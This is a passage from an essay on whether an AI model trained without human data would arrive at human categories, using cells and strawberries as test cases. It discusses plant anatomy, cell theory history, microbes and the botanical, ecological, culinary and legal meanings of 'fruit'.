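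Her argument from scale is stronger. Physics, as she describes it, is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale and don't fit together smoothly. For example, if you treat light as rays, the bright, shifting lines on the floor of a swimming pool should be infinitely bright. If you treat it as waves, their brightness is finite and there are fine fringes beside each line, but extracting the fringes takes special mathematics, and the explanation still refers to where the rays would have met. Similarly, physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity in geometrical form before they could say precisely how Einstein's theory reduces to it. Stakenborg infers that a model trained only on quantum simulations, or only on galaxies, might have categories that nobody could translate into ours. She allows that the environment pushes learners strongly towards some descriptions, and that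 they may agree over a wide range of scales that matter to people.

The best answer is to accept the patchwork but deny that it makes categories a matter of choice. Two observers who study the pool at the same scale will both find the bright lines. Even very different materials can show the same pattern. Near the temperature at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from that temperature, and the magnetism of certain magnets fades according to the same power. Stakenborg objects that the theory behind this, the renormalisation group, also requires physicists to choose how to average over small details. But experimenters can measure the power directly, without choosing any method of averaging, and they get the same value.

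Wentworth guesses that categories recur mainly because of locality, the fact that things affect one another only through the space between them. If so, universes with very different particles would have similar large-scale categories, as long as their physics was also local.

On this answer, a category is natural relative to a scale, and an observer who never works at that scale will not find it. That would seriously limit a model that only simulated electrons. But an AI that has to assemble a strawberry from supplies in a room has to work at more than one scale, because it must place molecules correctly and produce a fruit of the right size and shape.

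The history of chemistry gives some reason to doubt that more accurate models will abandon human categories at every scale. Sceptics of convergence suspect they will, since a much lower error may require entirely different concepts. But "gold" still refers to the same metal even though quantum mechanics replaced nearly everything chemists had believed about the inside of an atom.

### Where "apple" falls

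Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, was the most pessimistic about whether AIs share human categories. He wrote that an AI does not have thoughts built from human concepts and "is utterly alien on a staggering scale", giving the language model GPT-3 as an example. He says in the preamble that he is "not particularly happy" with the list, and his more recent position is milder.

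In June 2024 Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky's pessimism about shared categories was the main difference between them, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. Yudkowsky commented the next day that he expected an AI's categories to overlap noticeably with human ones in the purely predictive parts of its model of nature, and would not be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in categories that concern what one can do with things, and the least in those that refer to the system using them. One of his examples of the last kind was "easy to understand", since an AI that never experiences effort might sort problems by which of seven methods works on them and have no general idea of ease.

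This is much closer to Wentworth than the 2022 list was, so the 10 to 20% is best read as the chance that the stronger view is right. A former colleague at MIRI also remembers Yudkowsky as relatively optimistic about physical categories, because he thought a concept such as carbon atoms in a diamond was stable. In a much later reply, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still need the concept to predict people. He added that he would first want a powerful AI to do science and engineering, which shouldn't require many self-referring concepts. A human-blind model has no people to predict, so it would probably lack the concept "easy to understand", and it could form the category of fruit without it.

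When a reader asked for examples, the answer listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as self-referring, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not self-referring. Marriage is a surprising example because its boundary depends on human law and custom. But it doesn't depend on the mind of whoever is studying it, so an alien anthropologist could learn the category by watching people. A human-blind model could not, because it has no people to observe. So a category can be out of such a model's reach even if it doesn't refer to the observer.

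An apple is a physical object that grows on a tree, so the category looks predictive. But people also have the category because they eat apples, which puts part of it in Yudkowsky's middle grade. The two parts can give different boundaries. An investigator with no interest in food might well group trees of the genus *Malus* together, because they resemble one another in their flowers, their seeds and the five-chambered core of the fruit. Growers usually call the fruit a crab apple if it is less than two inches across, but the investigator would have no reason to draw a line there.

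## Whether physics picks out cells

Growers separate apples from crab apples at two inches across because they sell fruit. The category "cell" had no such practical origin. Nobody knew that cells existed until the 1660s, when Robert Hooke saw rows of tiny boxes in a slice of cork and named them after small rooms. Biologists have since found cells in every organism they have examined, so "cell" is a better candidate than "apple" for a category that physics alone would reveal. But biologists sometimes disagree about how many cells a tissue contains, and a strawberry plant has several of the tissues they disagree about.

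### Four properties that occur together

Nearly every cell has a closed membrane, steep differences in chemical concentration across that membrane, and a copy of the organism's genome. It also came from an earlier cell that divided in two.

Cells vary much more in size than in these respects. An *E. coli* bacterium is about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, most animal cells are 10 to 20 micrometres across, and cells in the flesh of a ripe fruit can reach a tenth of a millimetre or more. Some archaea, single-celled microbes that look like bacteria, are among the smallest cells. *Nano-Sized and Filterable Bacteria and Archaea* reports a diameter of about 0.4 micrometres for one species and a volume of 0.03 cubic micrometres for another, which is close to the volume of a sphere 0.4 micrometres across. The membrane is about 5 nanometres thick in almost all cells, or 1/4,000 of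 the width of an animal cell 20 micrometres across.

The chemical differences are large. The fluid around a mammal's cells contains about 145 millimoles of sodium per litre and 5 of potassium, while the inside of a cell contains about 10 of sodium and 140 of potassium. Free calcium is roughly 10,000 times scarcer inside than outside. (In an archaeon of 0.03 cubic micrometres, the usual concentration would amount to about two calcium ions, so the idea of a concentration hardly applies to the smallest cells.)

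An investigator who knew only physics could tell that the calcium difference needs explaining. The inside of an animal cell is typically about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, and calcium ions are positive, so the voltage pulls them in. If they could cross the membrane freely and nothing pumped them, they would settle at

*c*(inside) / *c*(outside) = exp(−*zV* / 26.7 mV),

where *z* is the charge of the ion, *V* is the voltage of the inside, and 26.7 millivolts is the thermal voltage at body temperature. For calcium, *z* is 2 and *V* is −70 millivolts, so calcium should be about 190 times more concentrated inside. The measured concentration is therefore around two million times lower than equilibrium would give, and something must be doing work to keep it there.

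The membrane also slows exchange between the cell and its surroundings. A small ion diffuses across the interior of an animal cell in well under a second, but it would take years to leak out through a membrane made only of lipids. Real membranes contain proteins that let particular ions through much faster, and cells open and close many of these. Even so, two points inside a cell generally affect each other much more quickly than either affects a point outside. This difference exists whether or not anyone is interested in cells, and it is the sort of arrangement in which a short summary of the inside can predict a lot.

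### What holds the cluster together

The membrane largely assembles itself. A lipid molecule has one end that attracts water and another that repels it, so in water lipids line up in a double layer with the water-repelling ends in the middle. A free edge would expose those ends to water, so the sheet tends to close into a bag. Shaking lipids in water produces such bags, called vesicles, without genes.

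Keeping the chemical differences also takes pumps in the membrane, which push ions against their natural direction of flow using energy that the cell gets mostly from a molecule called ATP. The pumps and the enzymes that make ATP are proteins, which ribosomes build from instructions in the genome. The membrane, in turn, stops these proteins from drifting away from the genes that specify them. A mutation that improves a pump therefore benefits the cell that carries it, which lets natural selection improve the whole arrangement. A growing cell also enlarges its existing membrane, and when it divides, each daughter cell gets a piece of that membrane along with a genome.

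If one part of this fails, the others soon fail too. A cell with a large hole in its membrane loses its ion differences, then its energy supply, and then its ability to repair the hole. This interdependence is a very good example of what Boyd meant by a mechanism that keeps properties together.

A few of the properties do make the others likely, as Slater requires. An object with a closed membrane and the genes for its own ribosomes is almost certainly a cell, and one can predict much else about it, including that it had ancestors. A closed membrane alone doesn't make the other properties likely, because cells shed many small vesicles that contain no genome, and a plant cell is full of closed compartments. Active pumping across the membrane is better evidence, though some of those compartments have pumps too.

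The cluster does not depend on one membrane chemistry. Bacteria and complex organisms build their membranes mainly from fatty acids. Archaea use branched chains with a different chemical link, as *The Cell Biology of Archaea* describes, yet they have the same four properties. This would be stronger evidence if archaea had evolved separately, but all known cells appear to share an ancestor, so nobody can yet say how much of the cluster physics requires and how much cells merely inherited.

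### Counting cells in a strawberry plant

The flesh of the fruit raises a problem for the first property. Plant cells have rigid walls, and fine channels called plasmodesmata pass through them from one cell to the next. Paniagua, Sinanaj and Benitez-Alfonso (2021), in *Plasmodesmata and their role in the regulation of phloem unloading*, describe a channel as a pore lined with the cell's outer membrane, with a thin tube of internal membrane down the middle. The outer membrane of one cell therefore continues into its neighbour's, so strictly speaking neither cell has a closed membrane of its own.

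In garden strawberries these channels are abundant between flesh cells and rare around the phloem, the tissue that brings sugar from the leaves. The phloem carries sap through rows of sieve elements connected by wide pores in their end walls. Sieve elements lose their nuclei as they mature, and each one depends on a companion cell beside it, which keeps its nucleus. Physiologists often treat a sieve element and its companion as one unit, and *An update on phloem transport* uses a single abbreviation for the pair.

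Water travels through a different tissue, the xylem. A xylem vessel element grows as a living cell, thickens its wall, and then dies. Its contents disappear and its end walls open, leaving a hollow tube. The boxes Hooke saw in cork were also the walls of dead cells, so the objects that gave cells their name had no membrane, ion pumps or genome.

Endosperm, the seed tissue that nourishes the embryo, is another case. It begins when a sperm cell fuses with a cell in the ovule. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2022) examined it in the woodland strawberry, *Fragaria vesca*, in *Mechanism of fertilization-induced auxin synthesis in the endosperm*. Two to four days after the flower opened, the endosperm was a thin tube with several nuclei around the edge and no walls between them. In most flowering plants, the nuclei keep dividing for a while before walls form.

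A hypothetical sample shows how much the criterion matters. It contains 1,000 flesh cells, one row of 20 sieve elements with a companion cell each, one row of 20 dead vessel elements, and a young endosperm with eight nuclei. A botany student who counted the endosperm as one cell would find 1,061 cells. The table compares four stricter ways of counting.

| Tissue | Closed outer membrane | Exactly one nucleus | Descent by division | Statistical boundary |
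|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesh cells | No, it continues into neighbours | Yes | Yes | Around each cell, with leaks |
| Sieve elements | No, and the end walls have wide pores | No nucleus | Yes | Around the whole row and its companions |
| Companion cells | No, it continues into the sieve element | Yes | Yes | Around the whole row and its sieve elements |
| Dead vessel elements | No membrane | No nucleus | Yes, but they cannot divide again | Around the whole pipe |
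| Young endosperm | Yes | No, it has eight | Not entirely, since it began with a fusion | Around the whole tube |
| **Count in the sample** | 2 | 1,020 | 1,061, if fusion is allowed | About 1,003 |

The first count is so low because even a few channels are enough to connect the phloem to the flesh. One of the two units is the endosperm, and the other is everything else alive in the sample. The second unit also extends beyond the sample, through most of the living plant and any neighbouring plants still attached by a runner. *Does Don Fisher's high-pressure manifold model account for phloem transport* notes that no such channels connect the seed coat to the endosperm or embryo, which is why the endosperm is separate. To reach them, sugar has to exit through one membrane and enter through another.

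An investigator who searched for closed membranes at any level would find other structures before cells. Most of a flesh cell's volume is a vacuole, a bag of acidic juice whose membrane does not pass through the channels. The concentration of hydrogen ions in the juice is several thousand times that in the surrounding fluid. A ripe flesh cell usually has one large vacuole, so counting vacuoles would give about the right number of flesh cells, even though the investigator would be counting a part of each cell rather than the cell itself.

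### How much leakage to allow

The figure of 1,003 for statistical boundaries rests on a judgement that the leaks between flesh cells are small enough to ignore and the flow between sieve elements is not. The exact definition of a Markov blanket does not settle this, because it does not specify how much dependence across a boundary is too much.

The channels occupy little of the wall, about 0.2% if there is one channel 50 nanometres wide in every square micrometre. However, their size is a poor guide to what gets through. Paniagua and colleagues mention channels in growing tissue that appeared to have no open space inside, although molecules moved easily between the cells.

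Physiologists measure the connection directly with a dye that can pass through the channels but not through a membrane. In strawberries, dye in the phloem mostly stays there. In grapes, it spreads into the flesh while the fruit is young but stops as the fruit ripens, when dense deposits seem to block the channels. In Chinese jujubes, the phloem connects to the flesh only in the middle stage of growth. A learner that defined objects by what flows between them might conclude that a ripening grape gains cells because its channels close. Nobody would describe the grape that way, but the learner would predict the movement of sugar well.

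Plant physiologists use a version of this alternative classification. They call the connected living contents of cells the symplast, and the walls and spaces outside the membranes the apoplast. These categories are often more useful than the individual cell for tracing a sugar molecule's route into the fruit. They are also real patterns, and a human-blind model could learn them alongside cells or instead of them.

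In the endosperm, the physical facts are clear even where the number of cells isn't. When Guo and colleagues disabled a gene called *FveAGL62*, walls formed too early and divided the tube into a single row of cells. The seeds dried up and the fruit stopped growing. Low levels of the hormone auxin seemed to be part of the cause. Of 42 mutant seeds treated with a synthetic auxin, five did not form early walls, while all 56 untreated mutants did. Even the treated seeds eventually died, so the early walls may be a symptom rather than the cause of death. *From the MMC Specification to Endosperm Cellularization in Arabidopsis* reports that in thale cress it is harmful for walls to form too early or not at all. So a model that predicts what happens to seeds has to represent whether walls separate the nuclei, however we classify the tube before they form.

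### One membrane, many nuclei

Like strawberry endosperm, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* goes through a stage with many nuclei inside a single membrane. In this stage it is a yellow sheet that crawls over rotting wood and contains millions of nuclei. If someone cuts the sheet in two, each half seals its edge and carries on living. If two compatible halves are put together, they fuse. So if a closed membrane makes a cell, cutting or fusing the slime mould changes the number of cells without altering much else.

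Different criteria for a cell also give different answers for giant algae. *Caulerpa* has parts that look like leaves, stems and roots, and can grow to more than a metre, but its many nuclei share one continuous cytoplasm (the material inside a cell apart from the nucleus). *Acetabularia*, which is shaped like a parasol and grows several centimetres tall, keeps a single nucleus in its base for most of its life. Both algae are single compartments, but only *Acetabularia* passes the one-nucleus test. It can also survive for weeks and grow a new cap after losing the part that contains its nucleus.

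The outer layer of the human placenta is larger still. At the end of pregnancy it is a single continuous compartment with tens of billions of nuclei and a surface of roughly a dozen square metres. It grows when smaller cells underneath fuse with it. A strict rule that cells come only from division would exclude it, along with the fertilised egg, which also begins with a fusion. Biologists avoid this problem by requiring only that cells come from earlier cells, by whatever process.

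In all of these cases the membrane is still a sharp boundary between inside and outside, but the inside is not divided into parts with one nucleus each. A physical model would correctly show the boundary and no partitions.

### Viruses, mitochondria and a microbe without a metabolism

A different question is whether small things with genes are cells at all. Viruses are the familiar case, and their size doesn't rule them out. Mimivirus, which infects amoebae, is about 750 nanometres across, almost twice the width of the smallest archaea. According to *Reassessing Viral Origins*, it has 1.2 million base pairs of DNA (the paired units that make up a genome) and over 900 genes, some of them for parts of the machinery that makes proteins. But it has no ribosomes, and like other viruses it doesn't divide. A virus comes apart inside its host, and the host's machinery makes parts that assemble into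 new viruses.

For a long time there seemed to be a clear gap between cells and viruses. *Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* explains that even the most dependent cellular parasites known had kept their ribosomes and could make ATP, while viruses had no ribosomes and could not make ATP. Then Takuro Nakayama's team in Japan isolated a single plankton cell from seawater, sequenced all the DNA that came with it, and found a circular genome of only 238,000 base pairs. The smallest archaeal genome then known had 490,000. The team suspected a software error, but different sequencing methods and assembly programs all produced the same circle. They named the organism *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, after a very small Shinto deity.

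Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) reports that more than half of *Sukunaarchaeum*'s genome is for copying its genes and making proteins from them. The genome includes genes for ribosomes, but no recognisable genes for processing nutrients, so the organism probably lives as a parasite. Early news reports suggested that it was turning into a virus, and the team's preprint encouraged this comparison. The final paper, published in October 2026, drops the comparison, as Cockerill (2026) points out in *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record*.

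Cells seemed to differ from viruses in two ways, by making energy and by having ribosomes. *Sukunaarchaeum* appears to have lost the ability to make energy but kept its ribosomes, so the gap is narrower than biologists thought, though it still exists. Nobody has seen the organism, so these conclusions call for some caution. Biologists infer that it has a membrane from its genes, about a quarter of which, by length, code for large membrane proteins. Some of its unfamiliar genes could also be metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition, though the microbial ecologist Puri López-García considers this a slim possibility.

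By contrast, the bacterium *Carsonella*, which lives inside sap-feeding insects, still makes nutrients for its host but has lost much of what it needs to reproduce by itself. Its genome is even smaller, at around 159,000 base pairs. The microbiologist Tim Williams describes such bacteria as on their way to becoming organelles, the working compartments inside a cell.

Mitochondria have already made that transition. They supply most of the ATP in complex cells, and *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* traces them to a free-living bacterium that merged with another microbe more than 1.5 billion years ago. A mitochondrion has some version of all four properties of a cell: closed membranes, a steep hydrogen-ion difference across one of them, its own DNA, and descent from an earlier mitochondrion by division.

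Most biologists still don't call a mitochondrion a cell. Nakayama's team gives the reason in *栄養もエネルギーも自分でつくらない微生物「スクナ古細菌」を発見* (2026), the University of Tsukuba's announcement of the *Sukunaarchaeum* paper. Mitochondria now depend on the host even to copy and use their genes, so they are not independent cells. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 of the thousand or more proteins that a mitochondrion uses, and the genes for the rest are in the nucleus.

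This is a sensible rule, and *Sukunaarchaeum* meets it. It is harder to apply to *Carsonella*, because bacteria that live inside insects have lost these abilities to different degrees. The gap between cells and viruses is real, but the range from free-living bacteria to organelles is fairly continuous.

A model's training data could make the gaps between cells and non-cells look cleaner than they are. Thijs Ettema, who studies archaeal genomes, told Quanta Magazine that standard surveys may flag very small genomes as incomplete and discard them. A human-blind model trained on the remaining genomes would find few intermediate cases, partly because a quality filter had already removed genomes that didn't match biologists' idea of what a genome should look like.

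### What biologists took the unit to be

Biologists have argued about the right unit for almost as long as they have had a theory of cells. Matthias Schleiden proposed in 1838 that plants consist of cells, and emphasised the nucleus and the cell wall. Theodor Schwann extended the idea to animals soon afterwards. *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends* separates two of Schwann's claims, as he did himself. The first was that all parts of plants and animals develop from cells. The second, which he considered more speculative, was that each cell has a life of its own and the life of the organism results from the lives of its cells.

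Both men wrongly thought new cells could form out of fluid, without a parent cell. *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories*, a nineteenth-century review, calls this "a most egregious error" and complains that a respected textbook still taught it in 1857. Rudolf Virchow popularised the correction that every cell comes from another cell. The descent criterion was therefore a later addition to the original theory.

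*The Schema and Organization of the Cell* (Liu, 2024) describes how Ernst Brücke argued in 1861 that a cell needs neither a membrane nor a nucleus. He helped to shift attention from the cell as a little bag with a nucleus to protoplasm, the living material inside. In 1892 the botanist Julius Sachs proposed a different unit, the "energid", which is a nucleus together with the protoplasm it governs. *Caulerpa* is then a great many energids in one container, and no longer an anomaly. The imaginary strawberry sample would contain 1,028 energids, because each of the eight nuclei in the endosperm counts separately. But in such cases energids have no surface, and nothing marks where the protoplasm of one nucleus stops and that of the next begins.

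In 1893 the zoologist Charles Otis Whitman attacked Schwann's more speculative claim, arguing that an embryo's organisation does not result from its division into cells, since embryos can reach similar forms with their material divided differently. Later experiments partly supported him. In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with five sets of chromosomes instead of two. Their cells were much larger than normal, but the animals were about the usual size because they had fewer cells. Several cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule, but in these newts one large cell could bend all the way round, and the tubule kept its shape.

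In 1991, the botanists Donald Kaplan and Wolfgang Hagemann revived a similar argument, using *Caulerpa* as evidence that a plant can form organs without dividing itself into cells. *The botanical multiverse of Peter Barlow* describes the "cell body", an idea that Daniel Mazia originated and the botanist Barlow developed. It treats the nucleus and the protein filaments attached to it as the basic unit of complex life. This idea has much the same appeal as Sachs's energid, and it also leaves out bacteria and archaea, which have no nucleus. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, by contrast, calls complex cells "cells within cells" because of their bacterial ancestry. That paper also defends the much more speculative view that cells are conscious, but the point about ancestry does not depend on it.

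None of these critics denied that membranes, nuclei or walls exist. They disagreed about which to treat as the unit, usually because they wanted to explain different things. Whitman was interested in form, Virchow in disease, and Sachs in how plants grow.

### What is firm and what is conventional

It is hard to name a biological category that supports more predictions than the cell. Someone who finds a membrane with ion pumps around a full set of genes can expect the thing to contain ribosomes, to have ancestors, and to die if the membrane tears. These predictions hold in a strawberry, a whale or a hot spring.

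Anyone who had to predict the chemistry of living tissue would probably arrive at the concept of a cell, because concentrations change so much over a few nanometres. People who study form or sugar transport sometimes do better with other units, but even they have to know where the membranes are. The evidence from machines is the weak point. The boundary-finding algorithm that searched a simulated cell labelled its membrane and nucleus separately and never the whole cell. That may reflect the settings, but an investigator could know all the parts of a cell without having a single variable for cells.

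There is a gap between cells and viruses, but the difference between cells and organelles is gradual. Plants have no natural dividing line between one cell and two, because plasmodesmata can be many or few, open or shut. Where a membrane exists, its edge is sharp enough for almost any purpose, but there is no edge between nuclei in a shared cytoplasm. So physics does seem to pick out cells as a kind of thing, but it doesn't always determine how many there are. Biologists have adopted conventions for sieve elements, endosperm and dead vessels, and nothing would lead a human-blind model to the same ones.

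An AI that copied a strawberry could avoid most of these disputes. If every wall, membrane and nucleus in the copy corresponds to one in the original, the two fruits have the same number of cells by any purely structural criterion, though not necessarily by descent. If the AI assembled the fruit from chemicals instead of growing it, the flesh would be physically indistinguishable from a strawberry's but would have no parent cells. Virchow's rule that every cell comes from another cell, taken literally, would imply that the copy contains no cells. It is better to conclude that descent is normally an excellent sign of a cell but not a requirement, since the copy's membranes and pumps would work just as the original's do.

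## Whether physics picks out fruits and strawberries

Whether physics picks out fruits depends on what "fruit" means. In botany, a fruit is the ripened ovary of a flower, the part that encloses the seeds. A strawberry flower has about two hundred tiny ovaries, and each ripens into an achene, a dry fruit with a single seed inside. The achenes are the specks on the strawberry's surface, and the red flesh is the swollen end of the flower stalk. A strawberry that an AI assembled from chemicals would still contain cells, but a botanist would deny that its flesh was fruit.

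### Four meanings of "fruit"

The botanical meaning covers many things that people don't usually call fruit, such as acorns, bean pods and grains of wheat. It excludes the soft red cup around a yew seed, because conifers have no ovaries. Ecologists who study what animals eat use the word differently. Eriksson (2016), in *Evolution of angiosperm seed disperser mutualisms*, counts anything that surrounds seeds with soft, edible pulp as a fleshy fruit, whichever part of the plant it grew from, and gives the strawberry as an example.

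Cooks use "fruit" in a third sense, which became a legal question in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). An American law of 1883 imposed a 10% duty on imported vegetables and none on fruit. Merchants who had paid the duty on tomatoes sued for a refund and lost in the US Supreme Court. Justice Horace Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers and peas. But he ruled that they were vegetables in common speech, and therefore in the tariff, because people usually eat them with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

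Sweetness does not separate what cooks call fruits from what they call vegetables. Tomatoes, which cooks treat as vegetables, contain about half as much sugar as strawberries. But lemons, which cooks treat as fruits, contain no more sugar than tomatoes, and carrots contain about as much as strawberries.

Lawmakers can also stipulate what "fruit" means. The EU's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001) required jam to contain fruit, usually at least 350 grams per kilogram. It listed carrots, sweet potatoes, tomatoes and rhubarb stalks as fruit "for the purposes of this Directive", which lets Portuguese producers sell their traditional carrot preserve as jam. The directive also allowed manufacturers to remove seeds and pips from the pulp, so a company could sieve out a strawberry's pips, which botanists call its fruits, and still sell the result as strawberry jam.

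| | Ripened ovary | Edible pulp around seeds | Dessert fruit | Fruit under the jam rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry flesh | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carrot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grain of wheat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red cup of a yew | No | Yes | No | No |

### Onions, cedars and the cook's point of view

Dupré, who holds that many overlapping classifications are equally real, has long used plants to argue for this view. One of his examples is that botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, although no cook would class them with lilies. Botanists have since moved onions to another family, but many other examples still hold. Timber merchants sell both cedar of Lebanon and western red cedar as cedar because both have fragrant wood that resists rot, although the first belongs to the pine family and the second to the cypress family.

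Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, objected that biologists might still find one account of species that integrates their different criteria. Dupré (1996) replied in a paper with the same main title. He conceded that everyday categories have no force by themselves. If biologists had discovered a single hierarchy of kinds, each with its own essence, the mismatch between cooks' and botanists' categories would show only that cooks classify for a different purpose. But biologists have not discovered one, and Dupré thinks they are unlikely to, because evolution is a mixture of processes. He concludes that there is no reason to rank a botanist's categories above a cook's, as long as the cook's are well grounded. Everyday categories rely on a few visible traits, as does any classification by form.

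He adds that botanists often have to classify plants by their form, because many plant lineages interbreed. When genes flow between two groups, ancestry alone does not determine which group a plant belongs to.

A realist can reply that "fruit" is several words with one spelling, and that each may track its own real pattern. The botanical meaning tracks how flowers develop, and the ecological meaning tracks how seeds travel. The two patterns are also causally connected. A strawberry, which is a fruit in the ecological sense, grows because of chemicals from its achenes, which are fruits in the botanical sense. In 1950 the botanist Jean Nitsch removed the achenes from young strawberries, and the flesh stopped growing. When he replaced them with a paste containing the hormone auxin, the flesh grew.

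This reply is close to Dupré's own view, since he also thinks that good categories capture something real. It works less well for the other two meanings. You can infer a little about a food's taste from the fact that people eat it for dessert, but the order of courses is a human custom. You learn nothing about carrots from the fact that they count as fruit under the jam rules. A model with no information about people could find the first two patterns in plants but would have no evidence for the other two.

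### Why there are fleshy fruits

Fleshy fruits are common enough to need an explanation. Eriksson reports them in 36 to 42% of woody species in temperate forests and 70 to 94% in tropical forests. They also evolved many times. The rose family, which includes strawberries, has about 3,000 species, and *Evolution of Rosaceae Fruit Types Based on Nuclear Phylogeny* uses hundreds of genes to reconstruct a family tree in which fleshy fruits arose independently from dry-fruited ancestors. The flesh also comes from different parts of the flower in different species. In a peach it is the wall of the ovary, while in an apple most of it is tissue from around the ovary.

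The animals that eat these fruits have changed more than the fruits have. About a quarter of the fruits in one fossil flora from 124 million years ago were already fleshy, though small. The variety of fruits peaked between 55 and 50 million years ago. Eriksson thinks the most important early eaters were probably multituberculates, an extinct group of mammals, and that birds and bats mostly began eating fruit later, when the range of fruits already existed. Because fleshy fruits outlasted their original eaters, the category doesn't look like the product of one animal's tastes.

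Fleshy fruits share more than a function. This matters because some philosophers deny that functional kinds, which group things only by what they do, are natural, since their members need not have any underlying structure in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of knives, which people can make from steel, glass or stone. *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content* (2026) compares 100 bananas, 160 mangoes and 80 black currants at different stages of ripening. As bananas become sweeter, they get softer and smell stronger, and mangoes follow the same pattern less closely. Currants get softer and darker. So a learner that never tasted anything could use firmness to predict sugar in plants that are only distantly related, and a variable for ripeness would help it do so.

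### Colour and scent as signals

The usual explanation for fleshy fruit is that animals eat the pulp and carry the seeds away. If this is right, a fruit's colour and smell should suit the senses of the animals that disperse it. Human colour words are a poor test of this, because a fruit that looks black to people may reflect strongly in the ultraviolet, which many birds can see. Valenta, Kalbitzer and colleagues (2018), in *The evolution of fruit colour*, therefore used spectrometers to measure ripe fruits and leaves from 97 plant species in Madagascar and Uganda. They divided the light each species reflected into ultraviolet, blue, green and red, then compared fruits that different animals disperse, allowing for the plants' ancestry and leaf colour.

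Fruits that only mammals disperse were greener, and those that birds disperse were redder. Closely related plants were no more alike in fruit colour than distant relatives, so inheritance from a common ancestor does not explain the pattern. But fruits reflected more ultraviolet light when the plant's leaves did, whichever animals ate the fruit, perhaps because reflecting it protects both from the sun.

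One result fits the theory less well. Most lemurs in Madagascar are red-green colour-blind, while the Ugandan monkeys and apes can tell red from green, yet the difference between mammal and bird fruits was much the same in both countries. Valenta and colleagues suggest that primates can rely on smell instead. Science News' *Lemur study suggests why some fruits smell so fruity* describes a test of that idea by Omer Nevo's team, which collected 434 unripe and 428 ripe fruits from 30 species in Madagascar. In the 19 species that depend largely on lemurs, the scent of ripening was more than twice as strong as in the others. Lemurs may also be able to use scent to judge a fruit's quality, since *Fruit scent as an honest signal for fruit quality*, which covers 77 figs from 14 trees, finds that scent carries information about nutrients.

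In *Fruit Traits Reflect Adaptation to Dispersers Along a Tropical Elevational Gradient*, Hazell, Kaina and colleagues (2025) looked for whole combinations of traits. They recorded 1,062 fruiting plants of 167 species on a mountain in Papua New Guinea, where there are no primates and the fruit-eating mammals are active at night. Earlier research had linked colours such as red and black to birds, and colours such as green and brown to mammals. Fruits in the colours linked to mammals had a median diameter of 14.06 millimetres, against 10.2 for those in the colours linked to birds. Most mammals can eat larger fruit than a bird can swallow. Among the 83 species that Hazell and colleagues could place on a family tree, size and colour had tended to evolve together in separate lineages.

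This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Hazell and colleagues judged colours by eye in what they call a pilot study. Altitude could also explain part of the pattern. Fruits higher up the mountain were smaller and more often bird-coloured, and the pigments that make fruit red, purple or black may protect plants from cold. *Why do understorey Licuala palm fruits turn from red to white* cites a survey of 3,163 species in which red and black fruits were more common where birds ate more of the fruit, but only in warm places. In cold places, those colours dominated even where mammals ate more. Colour alone is therefore a poor guide to which animals eat a fruit. The larger pattern, that seeds are surrounded by sugary pulp that changes as they mature, doesn't depend on classifying the colours correctly.

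### Observers inside the world

Even if birds and lemurs helped to shape fruit, that does not make the category depend on observers. Observer-independence concerns the investigators who form a category, and these animals are part of what the investigators study. A planet without animals would have no fleshy fruit, but this only shows that animals are one of the causes of fruit, as oxygen is one of the causes of rust. It does not make fruit a human invention.

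An investigator who knew nothing about human tastes could discover that soft, sugary tissue tends to surround seeds. To explain why plants put sugar into this tissue, the investigator would need to include animals in the model. Engineers who wanted a model with no information about humans would have to remove people from its data but keep other animals.

However, the evolutionary history of fruit makes agreement between different observers weaker evidence that fruit is a natural kind. People, monkeys and birds all notice ripe fruit, but plants whose fruit animals overlooked would have left fewer seedlings, so evolution has made this category unusually easy for animals to learn. A model that arrived at the same category from chemical measurements alone would be stronger evidence.

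### A hybrid from a French garden

Fleshy fruit evolved without human help, but people helped to produce the garden strawberry. In 1714 Amédée-François Frézier, a French military engineer, brought a few plants of a large-fruited strawberry home from Chile. They were female and bore little fruit by themselves. Growers in Brittany found that they fruited much better next to a North American species, which supplied the pollen. The two species crossed, and in 1766 the botanist Antoine Nicolas Duchesne recognised the garden strawberry as their hybrid.

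The plant has eight sets of seven chromosomes, whereas the woodland strawberry has two. Growers propagate each variety from runners, horizontal stems that put down roots and form new plants. The plants of one variety are therefore all clones, apart from new mutations.

People caused only part of this. Both parent species already had eight sets of chromosomes, and wild strawberries clone themselves by runners too. The two species also hybridise in the wild where they meet along the Pacific coast of North America. People brought the parents together in Europe, kept the seedlings with the best berries, and planted them all over the world.

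A model can detect a category without representing its cause. A geneticist can recognise a hybrid from its DNA without knowing whether a gardener or a bee carried the pollen. A model that learned from plant genomes could likewise find that some plants have eight chromosome sets and a mixture of Chilean and North American variants. It would find a tight cluster for each variety, because the plants of a variety are clones and nearly identical. It would also find a gap around the group, because strawberry species with different numbers of chromosome sets seldom produce fertile offspring together. Breeders have partly bridged some of the gaps between strawberries and their relatives. For example, the pink-flowered strawberries in garden centres descend from a cross with marsh cinquefoil.

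The word "strawberry" is less definite than the genetics. Shoppers use it to mean the hybrid, but hikers also use it for woodland strawberries. Ancestry doesn't settle which kind the hybrid belongs to either. Dupré argues that a hybrid can't belong to both parental kinds unless one accepts a very radical pluralism. A human-blind model could have separate variables for the variety, the hybrid and the whole genus, and "strawberry" could reasonably refer to at least two of them.

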